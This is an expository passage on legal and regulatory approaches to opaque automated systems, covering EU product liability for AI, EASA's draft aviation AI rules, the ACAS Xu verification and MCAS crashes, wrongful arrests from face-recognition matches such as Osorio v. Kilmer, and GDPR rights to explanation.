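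If the log shows the correct weight, perhaps nobody can explain why the network output 13.6 mg. The patient then relies on the presumption for complex cases. His expert testifies that the dose was more than three times what medical guidelines recommend, which makes a defect likely. The court can presume the defect. It can also presume the causal link if overdoses of this drug typically cause bleeding. The maker may respond with evidence that the liver disease caused the bleeding. The doctor's approval does not reduce the maker's liability, though the hospital may also be liable under national law.

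In the third claim, a courier scores 0.79 on a face check with a threshold of 0.80. The app wrongly locks him out for three weeks, and he loses €1,500 in earnings. His evidence may be better than the patient's, since the log contains the score, the threshold and the photo. But the directive does not cover his loss. Its recitals exclude claims based only on financial loss, privacy breaches or discrimination, so he would have no claim under the directive even if he proved that the software rejected him because of his skin colour.

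| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Passenger's broken leg and the wages she loses while it heals | Yes |
| The crashed car | No, because it is the defective product |
| Passenger's laptop, used at home and for work | Yes |
| Files on the laptop, used partly for work | No |
| Patient's treatment costs | Yes |
| Patient's pain and suffering | Only as far as national law compensates it |
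| Courier's earnings lost through the lockout | No |
| Depression that a doctor certifies and the lockout caused | Yes, if the check was defective |

The courier would not easily win the claim in the last row. The directive defines a defect as a lack of safety, and a court might not regard a mistaken refusal as a safety failure.

### Whether the presumption punishes complexity

Manufacturers object that the presumption for complex cases penalizes them for making complex products. The maker of a simple dosing rule can insist on full proof of a defect, while the maker of a neural network may face a presumption because its product is harder to understand, even if the network doses patients more accurately. Companies might then keep safer products off the market or charge more for them. Industry groups also warned that the rule would in practice reverse the burden of proof.

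The recitals in the European Union text address this objection. To benefit from the presumption, a claimant must show that a defect or causal link is likely, not just that the product is complex. The company can contest every part of the claim, including the alleged difficulty of proof. The stated reason for easing the burden is that manufacturers know far more about their products than the people injured by them.

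The protection this gives companies depends on what "likely" means, which the directive does not define. According to the recitals, national courts often require a high degree of probability. The presumption could make a large difference where they do, but it may change little in Ireland, where a civil claimant ordinarily has to show only that something is more probable than not.

Rebutting the presumption is harder for the maker of an opaque model. Suppose the dosing network made a serious error in only 1 of 10,000 test cases. That is good evidence that the network is generally safe, but it does not rule out that the 13.6 mg dose was one of the rare errors. The maker of an interpretable model could show how the model calculated the dose. The directive therefore gives companies a financial reason to prefer interpretable models, or at least to keep good logs, though it does not require interpretability.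 This seems a fair way to allocate losses, since the company chose the design and can insure against its failures. But patients would be worse off if the directive drove a more accurate network off the market.

### The withdrawn AI liability proposal

The directive covers claims against those who make or supply defective products. Many complaints about automated decisions instead concern the organisation that used the software, such as a hospital that ran a dosing program on unsuitable patients or a delivery company that ignored known errors in its face check. These claimants usually have to prove fault, meaning that the organisation was careless or caused harm intentionally.

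In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for these claims, with common rules on disclosing evidence and on the burden of proof. *EU AI Liability Directive*, an online copy of the proposal, justifies the rules by explaining that when an AI system comes between someone's careless act and the damage, its opacity can make the link extremely hard to prove. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024) revised the text to fit the EU's new AI Act. But in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

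The courier therefore has to rely on national law if he wants to sue the delivery company for negligence. The proposal would have helped him obtain evidence and prove causation, but he would still have needed a national law that compensates lost earnings.

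## European draft rules for AI in aviation

Product liability law applies after someone has been hurt, whereas aviation regulators examine a system before anyone flies with it and can refuse to approve it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft designs and drafts the technical rules for airlines, airports and air traffic control.

EASA's rules on AI are still drafts, and none is binding yet. Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, proposes general standards for AI that assists people or works alongside them. The notice responds to the EU AI Act, which applies to aviation mainly through changes to aviation law. The agency's AI Concept Paper is broader in scope but has less legal weight. EASA (2026) released the paper's proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. That issue adds advanced automation and further techniques,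 such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt the general standards to each part of aviation. It had not appeared by 10 September 2026, when Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had yet to answer the comments on the first. But the drafts already have some effect. EASA wrote in its 2023 roadmap that it was applying the first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular product.

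### Four levels of authority

EASA (2026) sorts AI by its relationship to the person using it. The radio and drone examples below are illustrations.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Sorts engine data for later study |
| 1: assistance | Supports a person who decides | Suggests a radio frequency to the pilot |
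| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts under human oversight | Changes the frequency while the pilot supervises |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Flies a cargo drone that nobody is steering |

Level 3 has two parts. A person can override the AI at Level 3A but not at Level 3B, according to Andrew Mitchell, a head of pilot training quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

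The levels measure how much authority a system has, regardless of its complexity. A neural network could be at Level 0 and have far less authority than a short rule that steers the aircraft by itself. EASA therefore uses a second measure, the harm a failure could cause, to decide how much evidence a developer must supply. It told Halldale that it will at first limit how critical a function AI may perform, and that safety-related AI may not keep learning in service. Developers must retrain a model on the ground and release the new version through a controlled process. This restriction also helps accident investigators, because they could not rerun the version that was flying if it had changed in flight.

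EASA likewise wants the level of explanation to be "fit for the safety and operational context", which may mean a great deal of information for a certification engineer and a single word for a pilot.

### What a pilot or controller should receive

The detailed objectives come from Issue 02 of the Concept Paper (March 2024), on which EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for the rulemaking, bases the new rules. Issue 02 calls the explanation for a pilot or air traffic controller operational explainability. The company seeking approval has to settle four matters:

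- **Content.** For each output, the company works out whether the user needs an explanation. Any explanation must be valid and unambiguous, and must help the user judge whether the output is appropriate.
- **Timing.** The explanation should arrive when the user can act on it, given how urgent the situation is.
- **Level of detail.** This depends on the task, the situation, the user's expertise and how far people generally trust the system. Users should be able to ask for more.
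- **Warnings.** The system should tell the user about unsafe operating conditions early enough to take corrective action, and training should cover how to respond.

A hypothetical landing aid uses a neural network to find the runway in camera images. Its developer has shown that it works when visibility is at least 5 km, but during an approach, fog cuts visibility to 2 km. A message such as "runway guidance unreliable: visibility" would give the pilot a reason to switch to other instruments, and it must appear while the aircraft is still high enough to do so safely. The pilot does not need a map of the pixels that influenced the network during the approach, but could ask for more detail after landing.

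The 5 km limit is part of what EASA calls the operational design domain, the conditions in which the AI component must work as intended. In Issue 02, EASA asks developers to build in monitors that check whether the inputs stay inside that domain, whether the outputs stay within their permitted limits, and the model's level of confidence.

A monitor of this kind can miss a failure caused by a condition the developer never thought to include. For example, if the fog is thin but the runway has unusual markings, every measured condition would be inside the domain, and the network could still produce a wrong output with high confidence.

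EASA leaves the company to determine how much explanation users need, subject to the agency's review. This freedom is sensible when users have only seconds to act, but if explanations are expensive, the company has a motive to conclude that users don't need them. EASA warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that regulators ask whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

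Developers are already building software that provides such explanations. Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in an EASA competition in September 2026, helps flight crews compare options and identify uncertainty. According to Ryan, the company says crews can trace the software's reasoning and the pilot still decides. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) describes a similar effort to add explanations to software that proposes safe routes to controllers.

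### What developers, authorities and investigators should receive

For engineers, authorities and investigators, Issue 02 sets objectives for development and post-operational explainability:

- **Content.** The company identifies everyone other than the end user who needs to understand the system, states what each needs, and documents the methods that will meet those needs. The methods may explain the whole model or individual outputs.
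- **Timing.** Developers and authorities receive the information during design and approval. Investigators receive it after the flight.
- **Level of detail.** The information must be deep enough to support the assurance case, the evidence that the system is safe.
- **Record.** The system must store the data needed to explain its behaviour and its interactions with the user, and someone must be able to retrieve them. The stored data include the results of the monitors.

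In the landing example, investigators could therefore see what the camera recorded, where the network placed the runway, when the visibility warning appeared and what the pilot did next. They could determine that the warning came too late without knowing why the network misread the image.

### Approving software that nobody can follow

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. EASA's drafts are less strict and allow neural networks if the developer can supply other evidence.

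Conventional aviation software follows a standard called DO-178C, under which engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and back. No one can do this with a neural network, because no particular weight corresponds to the requirement "find the runway". *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) adds that the standard assumes deterministic behaviour, with the same input always giving the same output. That objection is weaker, since a network with fixed weights can also be deterministic. The difficulty is that nobody can tell from the weights how the network will respond to a new image.

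EASA's substitute is learning assurance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen et al., 2026) describes it as the steps that give enough confidence that a developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The developer defines the operational design domain, shows that the training data represent it, and tests how well the network handles new and disturbed inputs.

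EASA also wants evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps. It suggests, as one method, dividing the domain into small boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026). Five inputs with ten intervals each give 100,000 boxes, which a computer can check, but 20 inputs give 100 billion billion. A camera image has many thousands of inputs, so for the landing aid the method could cover conditions such as visibility and sun angle, but not every possible picture.

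### ACAS Xu: proof without explanation

If a network is small enough, mathematicians can prove that some statements hold for every input in a range. The best-known case is an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The prototype gave one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn or strong right turn.

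The original design looked up its advice in a table. The table defined each situation by seven quantities, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, both aircraft's speeds and the previous advice. It held a score for each of the five options in about 120 million situations, or about 600 million numbers, and took up more than 2 gigabytes. Werner and colleagues note that tables this large are hard to store on certified aircraft hardware.

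Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. Each had five inputs, six layers of 50 units and five outputs, for a total of 13,305 adjustable numbers. Together they had about 600,000, a thousandth as many numbers as the table held, and took up less than 3 megabytes. The networks did not copy every score exactly, so someone had to check whether the differences could be dangerous.

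Guy Katz and colleagues did this in *Reluplex* (2017), a paper named after their verification program. Each of the 300 units in a network adds up weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If engineers knew which happened in every unit, the network would reduce to a plain sum like the dosing rule, and they could answer questions about it with ordinary algebra. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. Reluplex leaves both possibilities open for each unit and splits the problem into cases only when necessary.

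To prove a property, the program searches for an input that violates it. If it completes the search and finds none, the property holds for every input in the stated range, including those that no test covered. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that this matters for certification because no finite set of tests can establish correct behaviour across the whole input space, which may be large.

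The researchers checked ten properties, several of them on only one of the 45 networks:

| Result | Properties |
|---|---|
| Proved for every network checked | 6 |
| Proved for 41 networks, undecided for 4 | 1 |
| Violated by at least one network | 2 |
| Undecided when time ran out | 1 |

One proved property applies when another aircraft is straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away (about 460 to 550 metres), and flying towards the drone, with both aircraft moving very fast. In that case, the network never advises "clear of conflict". This is only modestly reassuring, because at those speeds the aircraft would close that distance in less than a second, and the proof does not show that the advice came early enough.

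One property the network violated is that, when the two aircraft are far apart in height and its previous advice was a weak left turn, it should either repeat that advice or indicate that the conflict is over. Reluplex found a situation in which the network did neither, which gave developers a specific fault to repair.

Proofs like these have three limits. People choose which properties to prove and may leave out an important one. Each property here concerns a single piece of advice, not a whole encounter in which both aircraft keep moving. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but an aircraft's computer rounds its numbers.

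The proofs do not explain why the network selects a left turn, but neither did the table it replaced. An engineer could look up any of the table's 600 million entries, but nobody could understand them all. Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid design called a Safety Net, which saves memory while keeping the compressed data correct. One way to do this is to store the table entries that the network gets wrong and look those up instead.

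An operator has only seconds to act in this task, so proof and testing seem a better basis for approval than a post-hoc explanation, provided the operator knows what the system does, when it may fail and how to take over.

### MCAS: a simple rule that pilots did not know about

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX lacked that knowledge about a system called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). Two of these aircraft crashed within five months and killed 346 people. MCAS was conventional software, so EASA's AI drafts would not have covered it, and its logic was short:

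1. MCAS acts if the flaps are up, the autopilot is off, and a sensor indicates that the nose is pointing too high relative to the oncoming air.
2. It moves the horizontal tail to push the nose down, by up to 2.5 degrees over about ten seconds.
3. If the pilot uses the switches on the control column to raise the nose again, MCAS stops. It acts again five seconds after the pilot releases them if the sensor reading is still too high.

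The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS read only one at a time. Anyone who knew the rule could work out that MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly if that sensor stuck at a high reading.

In March 2016, Boeing asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training, and the FAA agreed. Boeing was then extending MCAS to lower speeds, with larger movements of the tail, but the FAA group that decided on training did not know this. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that group, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. A jury acquitted one of the two, Mark Forkner, in 2022.

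On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had faced the same fault, cut power to the tail's motor and landed safely.

That earlier flight supports Boeing's reason for saying so little. Pilots already had a checklist for a tail that moves when it should not, and they could follow it whatever the cause. But the NTSB concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not realistically tested its assumption that pilots would respond this way. A faulty sensor also set off other alarms, such as a shaking control column and conflicting speed readings, which could distract a crew from the checklist.

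Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors in their 2019 report, including Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, the reliance on one sensor, and the lack of information about MCAS in manuals and training. A US House of Representatives committee reached similar conclusions in 2020 and also blamed the FAA's weak oversight of Boeing.

Boeing described MCAS to airlines in November 2018, but a second crash followed on 10 March 2019, when a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The pilots cut the power to the tail's motor, but at high speed they could not move the tail by hand. The power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. Ethiopian investigators attributed the crash to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had contributed but objected that the investigators had neglected the crew's handling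 of the aircraft, including its excessive speed.

Disclosure and interpretability are therefore different requirements. MCAS would have complied with a law that required only interpretable models. Researchers have published the weights of the ACAS Xu networks, so those networks would have complied with a law that required only publication.

The Lion Air crew needed to know that the system existed, what it would feel like when it acted on a false reading, and which switches would stop it, but they did not need the code. EASA's Level 2 depends on human oversight, and people cannot oversee a system they have never heard of. The Ethiopian crash shows that pilots may also need practice and a design that leaves them time to respond.

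Before the MAX flew passengers again, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and never pushes harder than pilots can counter with the control column. Pilots also had to train in a simulator.

### The US approach

After the crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers of large passenger aircraft must tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a command from the crew, and how it can fail. The Act addresses the secrecy around MCAS but does not require these systems to be interpretable.

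The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. Like EASA, the FAA plans to start with lower-risk uses, and it separates AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in service. The roadmap has no equivalent of EASA's four levels or its list of explainability objectives. While EASA writes of "human-AI teaming", the FAA warns against treating AI as a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and operate it.

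The two agencies may still end up asking for much the same evidence. The FAA and Boeing belonged to the group that helped develop EASA's 2025 proposal, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. European and US standards bodies are also writing a shared process for certifying AI, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* gives December 2026 as the target date for the European version.

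## An arrest based on a face match: Osorio v. Kilmer

Police in the United States don't need approval like EASA's before they search for a suspect with face recognition software. Judges usually examine such a search only if police mention it when they ask for a warrant, or if someone sues. Alain Vizcay Osorio sued after a face recognition search led to his arrest. In November 2026 a federal judge in the Eastern District of Kentucky refused to dismiss his suit, Osorio v. Kilmer (No. 2:26-cv-00004).

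### The cheque, the search and the arrest

On 30 August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, apparently with a fake Texas driving licence. The teller refused, and he left. According to *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man*, in the newsletter Uniting Now (2026), Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still of the man from the bank's security camera through face recognition software. The software returned an old booking photo of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and someone else's Facebook profile, so at least one of the results had to be wrong.

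Kilmer chose Osorio for reasons not given in the suit. Osorio alleges that he and the man in the footage had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair, and that Kilmer did nothing further to confirm the match. Under the police department's own policy, a match is a lead and cannot establish identity by itself. When Kilmer applied for an arrest warrant, he wrote that he had used "investigatory tools" and did not mention face recognition.

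Police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025 and took him to Kentucky to face felony forgery charges. He spent more than two weeks in jail before he got out on bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 7 May 2025, after he proved he was at work in Nebraska at the time of the crime. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) dates the arrest to 2024, but that was the year of the attempted fraud.

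Osorio sued Kilmer in January 2026 for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

### How a search produces candidates

A one-to-many search runs the same comparison as a courier's selfie check, but against every photo in a database. A neural network turns each face into a vector, a list of typically several hundred numbers. During training, developers adjust the network until it produces similar vectors for photos of the same person and dissimilar vectors for photos of different people.

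The cosine is a common measure of similarity. The software scales each vector to length 1, multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products. If each face were described by only two numbers, the suspect's photo might be (0.6, 0.8). A database photo at (0.8, 0.6) would then score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and one at (1, 0) would score 0.6. Identical vectors score 1.

The software can show the detective every photo that scores above a threshold, or a fixed number of the highest-ranked photos. If it always shows the top 20, it will show 20 faces even when the culprit is not in the database.

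A lower match threshold flags more culprits but also more innocent people. Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions* (2026) compares setting the threshold to designing tests for infectious diseases, where designers often accept extra false alarms to avoid missing a contagious patient. That works in medicine because a professional then looks into each case.

Even a tiny error rate produces false candidates if the database is large enough. Their expected number is the false match rate (the chance that an innocent person's photo scores above the threshold) times the number of people in the database.

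| False match rate | 100,000 people | 1 million people | 50 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 10 | 500 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 1 | 50 |

Suppose a database holds 1 million people and the software has a false match rate of 1 in 1 million. The culprit is in the database half the time, and the software finds him in 90% of those cases. In 100 searches, it will return 45 culprits and about 100 innocent people, so each candidate has a 31% chance of being the culprit.

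Detroit's former police chief, James Craig, thought his city's odds were much worse. He said that if officers used the technology by itself, it would misidentify people about 96% of the time. The American Civil Liberties Union quotes him in its *First Amended Complaint* (2023) on behalf of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020. One would expect that rate if a search returned 25 candidates and only one was right.

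The table also applies one error rate to every photo, but the actual rate varies. Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues found in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2024) that a blurred or low-resolution image of the suspect can greatly increase false identifications. Security camera stills are often of that quality. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software, reported in 2019 that false positives in one-to-many searches were more common for African American women.

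A detective who sees only a score learns none of this. Police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon partly because of a 93% match, according to *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* (Torpey, 2026). A similarity score measures how close two vectors are, so this figure is not a 93% chance of guilt. The chance that the two vectors belong to the same person also depends on the size of the database and on whether the culprit is in it.

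### Why the judge let the suit continue

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires probable cause for an arrest, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the suspect committed a crime. Courts have never defined probable cause as a percentage, and it requires much less proof than a conviction.

Judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Police must decide for themselves whether there is probable cause, not leave it to a program. According to Uniting Now, he compared relying on an unverified match to shaking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. The comparison is unfair, because a search that narrows a million people to two candidates is much more informative than a random answer. But Kilmer could not tell from the results whether either candidate was the right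 man.

An officer who obtains a warrant can usually rely on it as a defence, because a judge has approved the arrest. The defence fails if the officer misled that judge. Under a rule dating to the Supreme Court's decision in Franks v. Delaware (1978), a court corrects the officer's false statements and asks whether the application would still have shown probable cause. Courts apply the same test to facts an officer deliberately or recklessly left out. ID Tech reports that Meredith saw "good reason" to believe Kilmer would not have got his warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio.

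Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a right so clearly established that any reasonable official would have known about it. Plaintiffs usually need an earlier ruling on very similar facts, which is hard to find for a new technology. Courts make an exception for obvious violations, and Meredith considered this mistake obvious enough to refuse immunity at this stage.

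On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Kilmer can still present evidence that he did more to check the match. He can claim immunity again once both sides have gathered their evidence, or appeal the refusal of immunity straight away. Other judges, even in the same district, do not have to follow the decision. Meredith did not have to say how much corroboration is enough, because Osorio alleged that there was none.

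### What an explanation of the match could add

The match score alone gave Kilmer nothing to test. A witness who recognises a man by the scar on his chin gives police a feature to check. If the software had explained its match by listing the numbers in the face vector, Kilmer would still have had no such feature to check, because those numbers do not stand for scars or chins.

Researchers have tried to fill this gap with heat maps, a form of feature importance that colours the parts of a face that most affected the score. In *Explainable Face Recognition*, Williford, May and Byrne (2020) tested these maps by digitally replacing one feature in a photo, such as the nose, so that the photo showed a slightly different person. A good map should then highlight the nose as what the software used to tell the two apart. Some methods did far better than others on 3,648 such tests.

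*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) reported a more basic fault in some popular saliency methods. When the researchers scrambled the weights of image-recognition networks, destroying what the networks had learned, these methods still produced nearly the same maps. A detective could find such a map convincing even though it had little to do with the match.

A faithful map might have helped Osorio a little. If it had shown that the match rested mainly on the beard, Kilmer might have looked again at the head shape. But the map could also have made Kilmer more confident in the match, because a coloured picture of two faces looks like evidence.

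Long before this case, legal scholars had argued over what police should have to explain. In *Plausible Cause*, Brennan-Marquez (2017) imagines a program that flags a New York apartment as suspicious. The police ask for a search warrant, offering only the program's accuracy rate as support. He argues that no accuracy rate should be enough on its own, because probable cause requires police to explain why the facts they observed point to a crime, so that a judge can examine their reasoning.

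The Supreme Court's 2003 decision in Maryland v. Pringle shows why the percentage may not be decisive. Police found cocaine in a car with three men in it, none of whom admitted owning the drugs, and the Court allowed the arrest of any of them. The odds for each man may have been little better than the 31% in the example above. But the police could explain why they suspected the men, who were together in a small car with the drugs within reach. Kilmer could only have said that a program had produced Osorio's name.

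Selbst (2017), in *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*, replies that an explanation has to be tied to a question. This seems right, and it shows the weakness of heat maps in a case like Osorio's. A heat map shows which pixels raised the score, but the judge who signs a warrant needs to know whether Osorio was in the bank. Osorio's employer could have answered that in a phone call, without knowing anything about neural networks. Corroboration can therefore answer the judge's question when an explanation of the model cannot.

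Facts about the search are more useful to a judge or a defendant than an explanation of the network. They include the image police used, any edits they made to it, the other candidates and their scores, and the software's error rate. In State v. Arteaga (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a defendant this kind of information. Fan (2025), writing in the Minnesota Law Review, proposes that prosecutors tell defendants before trial when face recognition was used to identify them, and that experts explain to juries how such identifications fail. In Osorio's case, the judge would have learned more from knowing there was a second candidate than from any heat map.

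### How well people review the candidates

Police departments often answer that an officer compares the faces before anyone acts on a match. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested this kind of review in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. Participants saw a target photo and a list of candidates from a system that screens passport applications for fraud, and had to decide which candidate, if any, was the same person. They got more than half of the adult faces wrong. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist examiners with long training scored 20 percentage points higher, so training can help, but few detectives have it.

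The task is hard partly because the software has already removed the easy cases. Everyone left on the list resembles the suspect.

The software's result also influences the reviewer. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, asked volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some first saw an earlier decision on whether the faces matched. Seeing that decision shifted their ratings by a full step on the scale, whether they believed it came from a computer or a person.

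The order of the list matters as well, at least for fingerprints. Dror and colleagues (2012) included altered lists in the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners. The examiners were more likely to wrongly identify a print as a match if it was near the top of the list, and sometimes did so when the right print was further down.

### Corroboration that depends on the match

A witness asked to confirm a face match can repeat the software's mistake instead of catching it. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face search suggested her and the victim picked her photo from a lineup. She was eight months pregnant and was getting her children ready for school when police arrested her. She spent 10 hours in jail.

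In a brief in her lawsuit, the ACLU (2024) argued that such a lineup is inherently suggestive. The software selects a person because she looks like the culprit. If police then place her photo among photos of people who look less like the culprit, the witness is likely to choose her even if she is innocent. The witness's choice rests on the same resemblance as the search, so it adds little evidence.

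Despite this argument, Judge Judith Levy dismissed the case against the officer, though she found the arrest troubling, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports. The lineup probably explains much of the difference from Osorio's case, since the Detroit officer could cite evidence besides the match.

Detroit had already accepted the point about lineups. Its officers arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in January 2020, after software matched him to footage from a boutique. They held him overnight before showing him the pictures, and he told them, "No, this is not me", as Jones (2026) recounts. When the city settled his suit in 2024, it agreed that police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face search or a lineup that directly follows one.

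Dillon's case also involved a photo lineup, and his lawyers say that police already had evidence in his favour. Police suspected him of trying to abduct a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, where the suspect was supposedly a regular. Dillon lived in Fort Myers, several hours' drive away. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), a licence-plate database search indicated that his vehicles had not been in the area around that time, and the officer left this out of the warrant application. Torpey reports that a further version of the complaint, which his lawyers proposed on 30 November 2026, adds that other face searches had contradicted the match. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, police had independent evidence that the judge never saw, so a duty to corroborate the match would have needed to come with a duty to disclose such evidence.

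Some people whom police wrongly arrested lost far more time than Woodruff did. In July 2025, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps, aged 50, at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children. She spent six months in jail over a mistaken face match in a Fargo, North Dakota, police investigation. In 2026 she sued the city and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a 38-year-old father in Jacksonville who lost $45,000 and had to live apart from his daughter under a court order.

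CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. The true number is probably higher, because defendants can't easily trace an arrest to a face search if the police file mentions only "investigatory tools".

### Matches as leads

Police argue that a face match is a useful starting point. In 2018, they used face recognition to identify a gunman who had killed five people at the Capital Gazette newspaper in Maryland and refused to give his name. A search can also help a defendant. In Florida, Andrew Conlyn was charged with vehicular homicide. His lawyer used Clearview AI's software to find a passer-by who had pulled Conlyn from the passenger seat of the car, and the witness's account cleared him.

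Face recognition software can be very accurate with good photos. In NIST's 2018 tests, the best program failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches of a database of 12 million people. Eyewitness identification, the older alternative, has a bad record too. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to most of the US convictions that DNA tests have overturned.

The earlier example of the 31% candidate supports the police's position. A detective with no suspect would be foolish to ignore him, and if the detective calls the candidate's employer before applying for a warrant, an innocent man may never learn that he was on a list. The ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025) likens a match to an anonymous tip. The group means this as a criticism, but police may follow up anonymous tips, and they can arrest someone if what they find corroborates the tip.

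Many rules now reflect this position. In a model police policy dated May 2025, the Kentucky League of Cities endorses the technology as a benefit to public safety but says that a match does not by itself establish probable cause (KLC 2025). A 2024 Maryland law requires additional, independently obtained evidence. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

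Florence already had such a policy when Kilmer applied for his warrant, so a written rule does little unless breaking it has consequences. One possible consequence is a damages suit like Osorio's, and another is the loss of evidence. In Cleveland, police investigating a murder in February 2024 ran a face search that returned photos of several people, and they focused on a man named Tolbert. They did not tell the judge about the face search when they applied for a warrant for his home, according to the ACLU of Ohio. Clearview's results carried a warning that they are not a reliable identification.

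Police found evidence in the house, and prosecutors charged Tolbert with murder. The trial judge excluded that evidence because the warrant was invalid, and prosecutors appealed. A brief in the appeal, published by NACDL, the national association of criminal defence lawyers, argues that the detective made false statements in the warrant application intentionally or recklessly. Excluding evidence can let a guilty person go free, which is a serious consequence of an omission that one honest paragraph in the application would have avoided.

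## What EU law counts as an explanation: the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Police in the Osorio and Tolbert cases left the face search out of their warrant applications. In the European Union, a person rejected by a company's software can ask the company how it reached the decision. This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers companies and most public bodies. Police investigations fall under a separate directive.

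*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU, gives the fullest statement of what an explanation must contain. The case concerns a credit score, but the articles it interprets apply to any decision made by software alone that seriously affects someone. They can therefore also protect a courier whose work app locks him out after a face check.

### Articles 22 and 15(1)(h)

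Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A lockout that costs a courier three weeks' earnings would very likely qualify, but a failed selfie that he can retake a minute later probably would not.

A company may make these decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, state their view and contest the decision. Because face checks use biometric data, Article 22(4) also requires either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

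Article 15(1)(h) lets a person find out whether such a decision took place and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the decision's significance and expected consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require the company to provide the same information without waiting for a request.

None of these articles contains the word "explanation". Recital 71 mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision reached", but recitals guide the interpretation of a law and do not create rights by themselves. Scholars therefore disagreed about whether the right existed.

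Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. They thought a company should at least be able to say how inputs relate to predictions, for example whether belonging to a minority makes a loan less likely.

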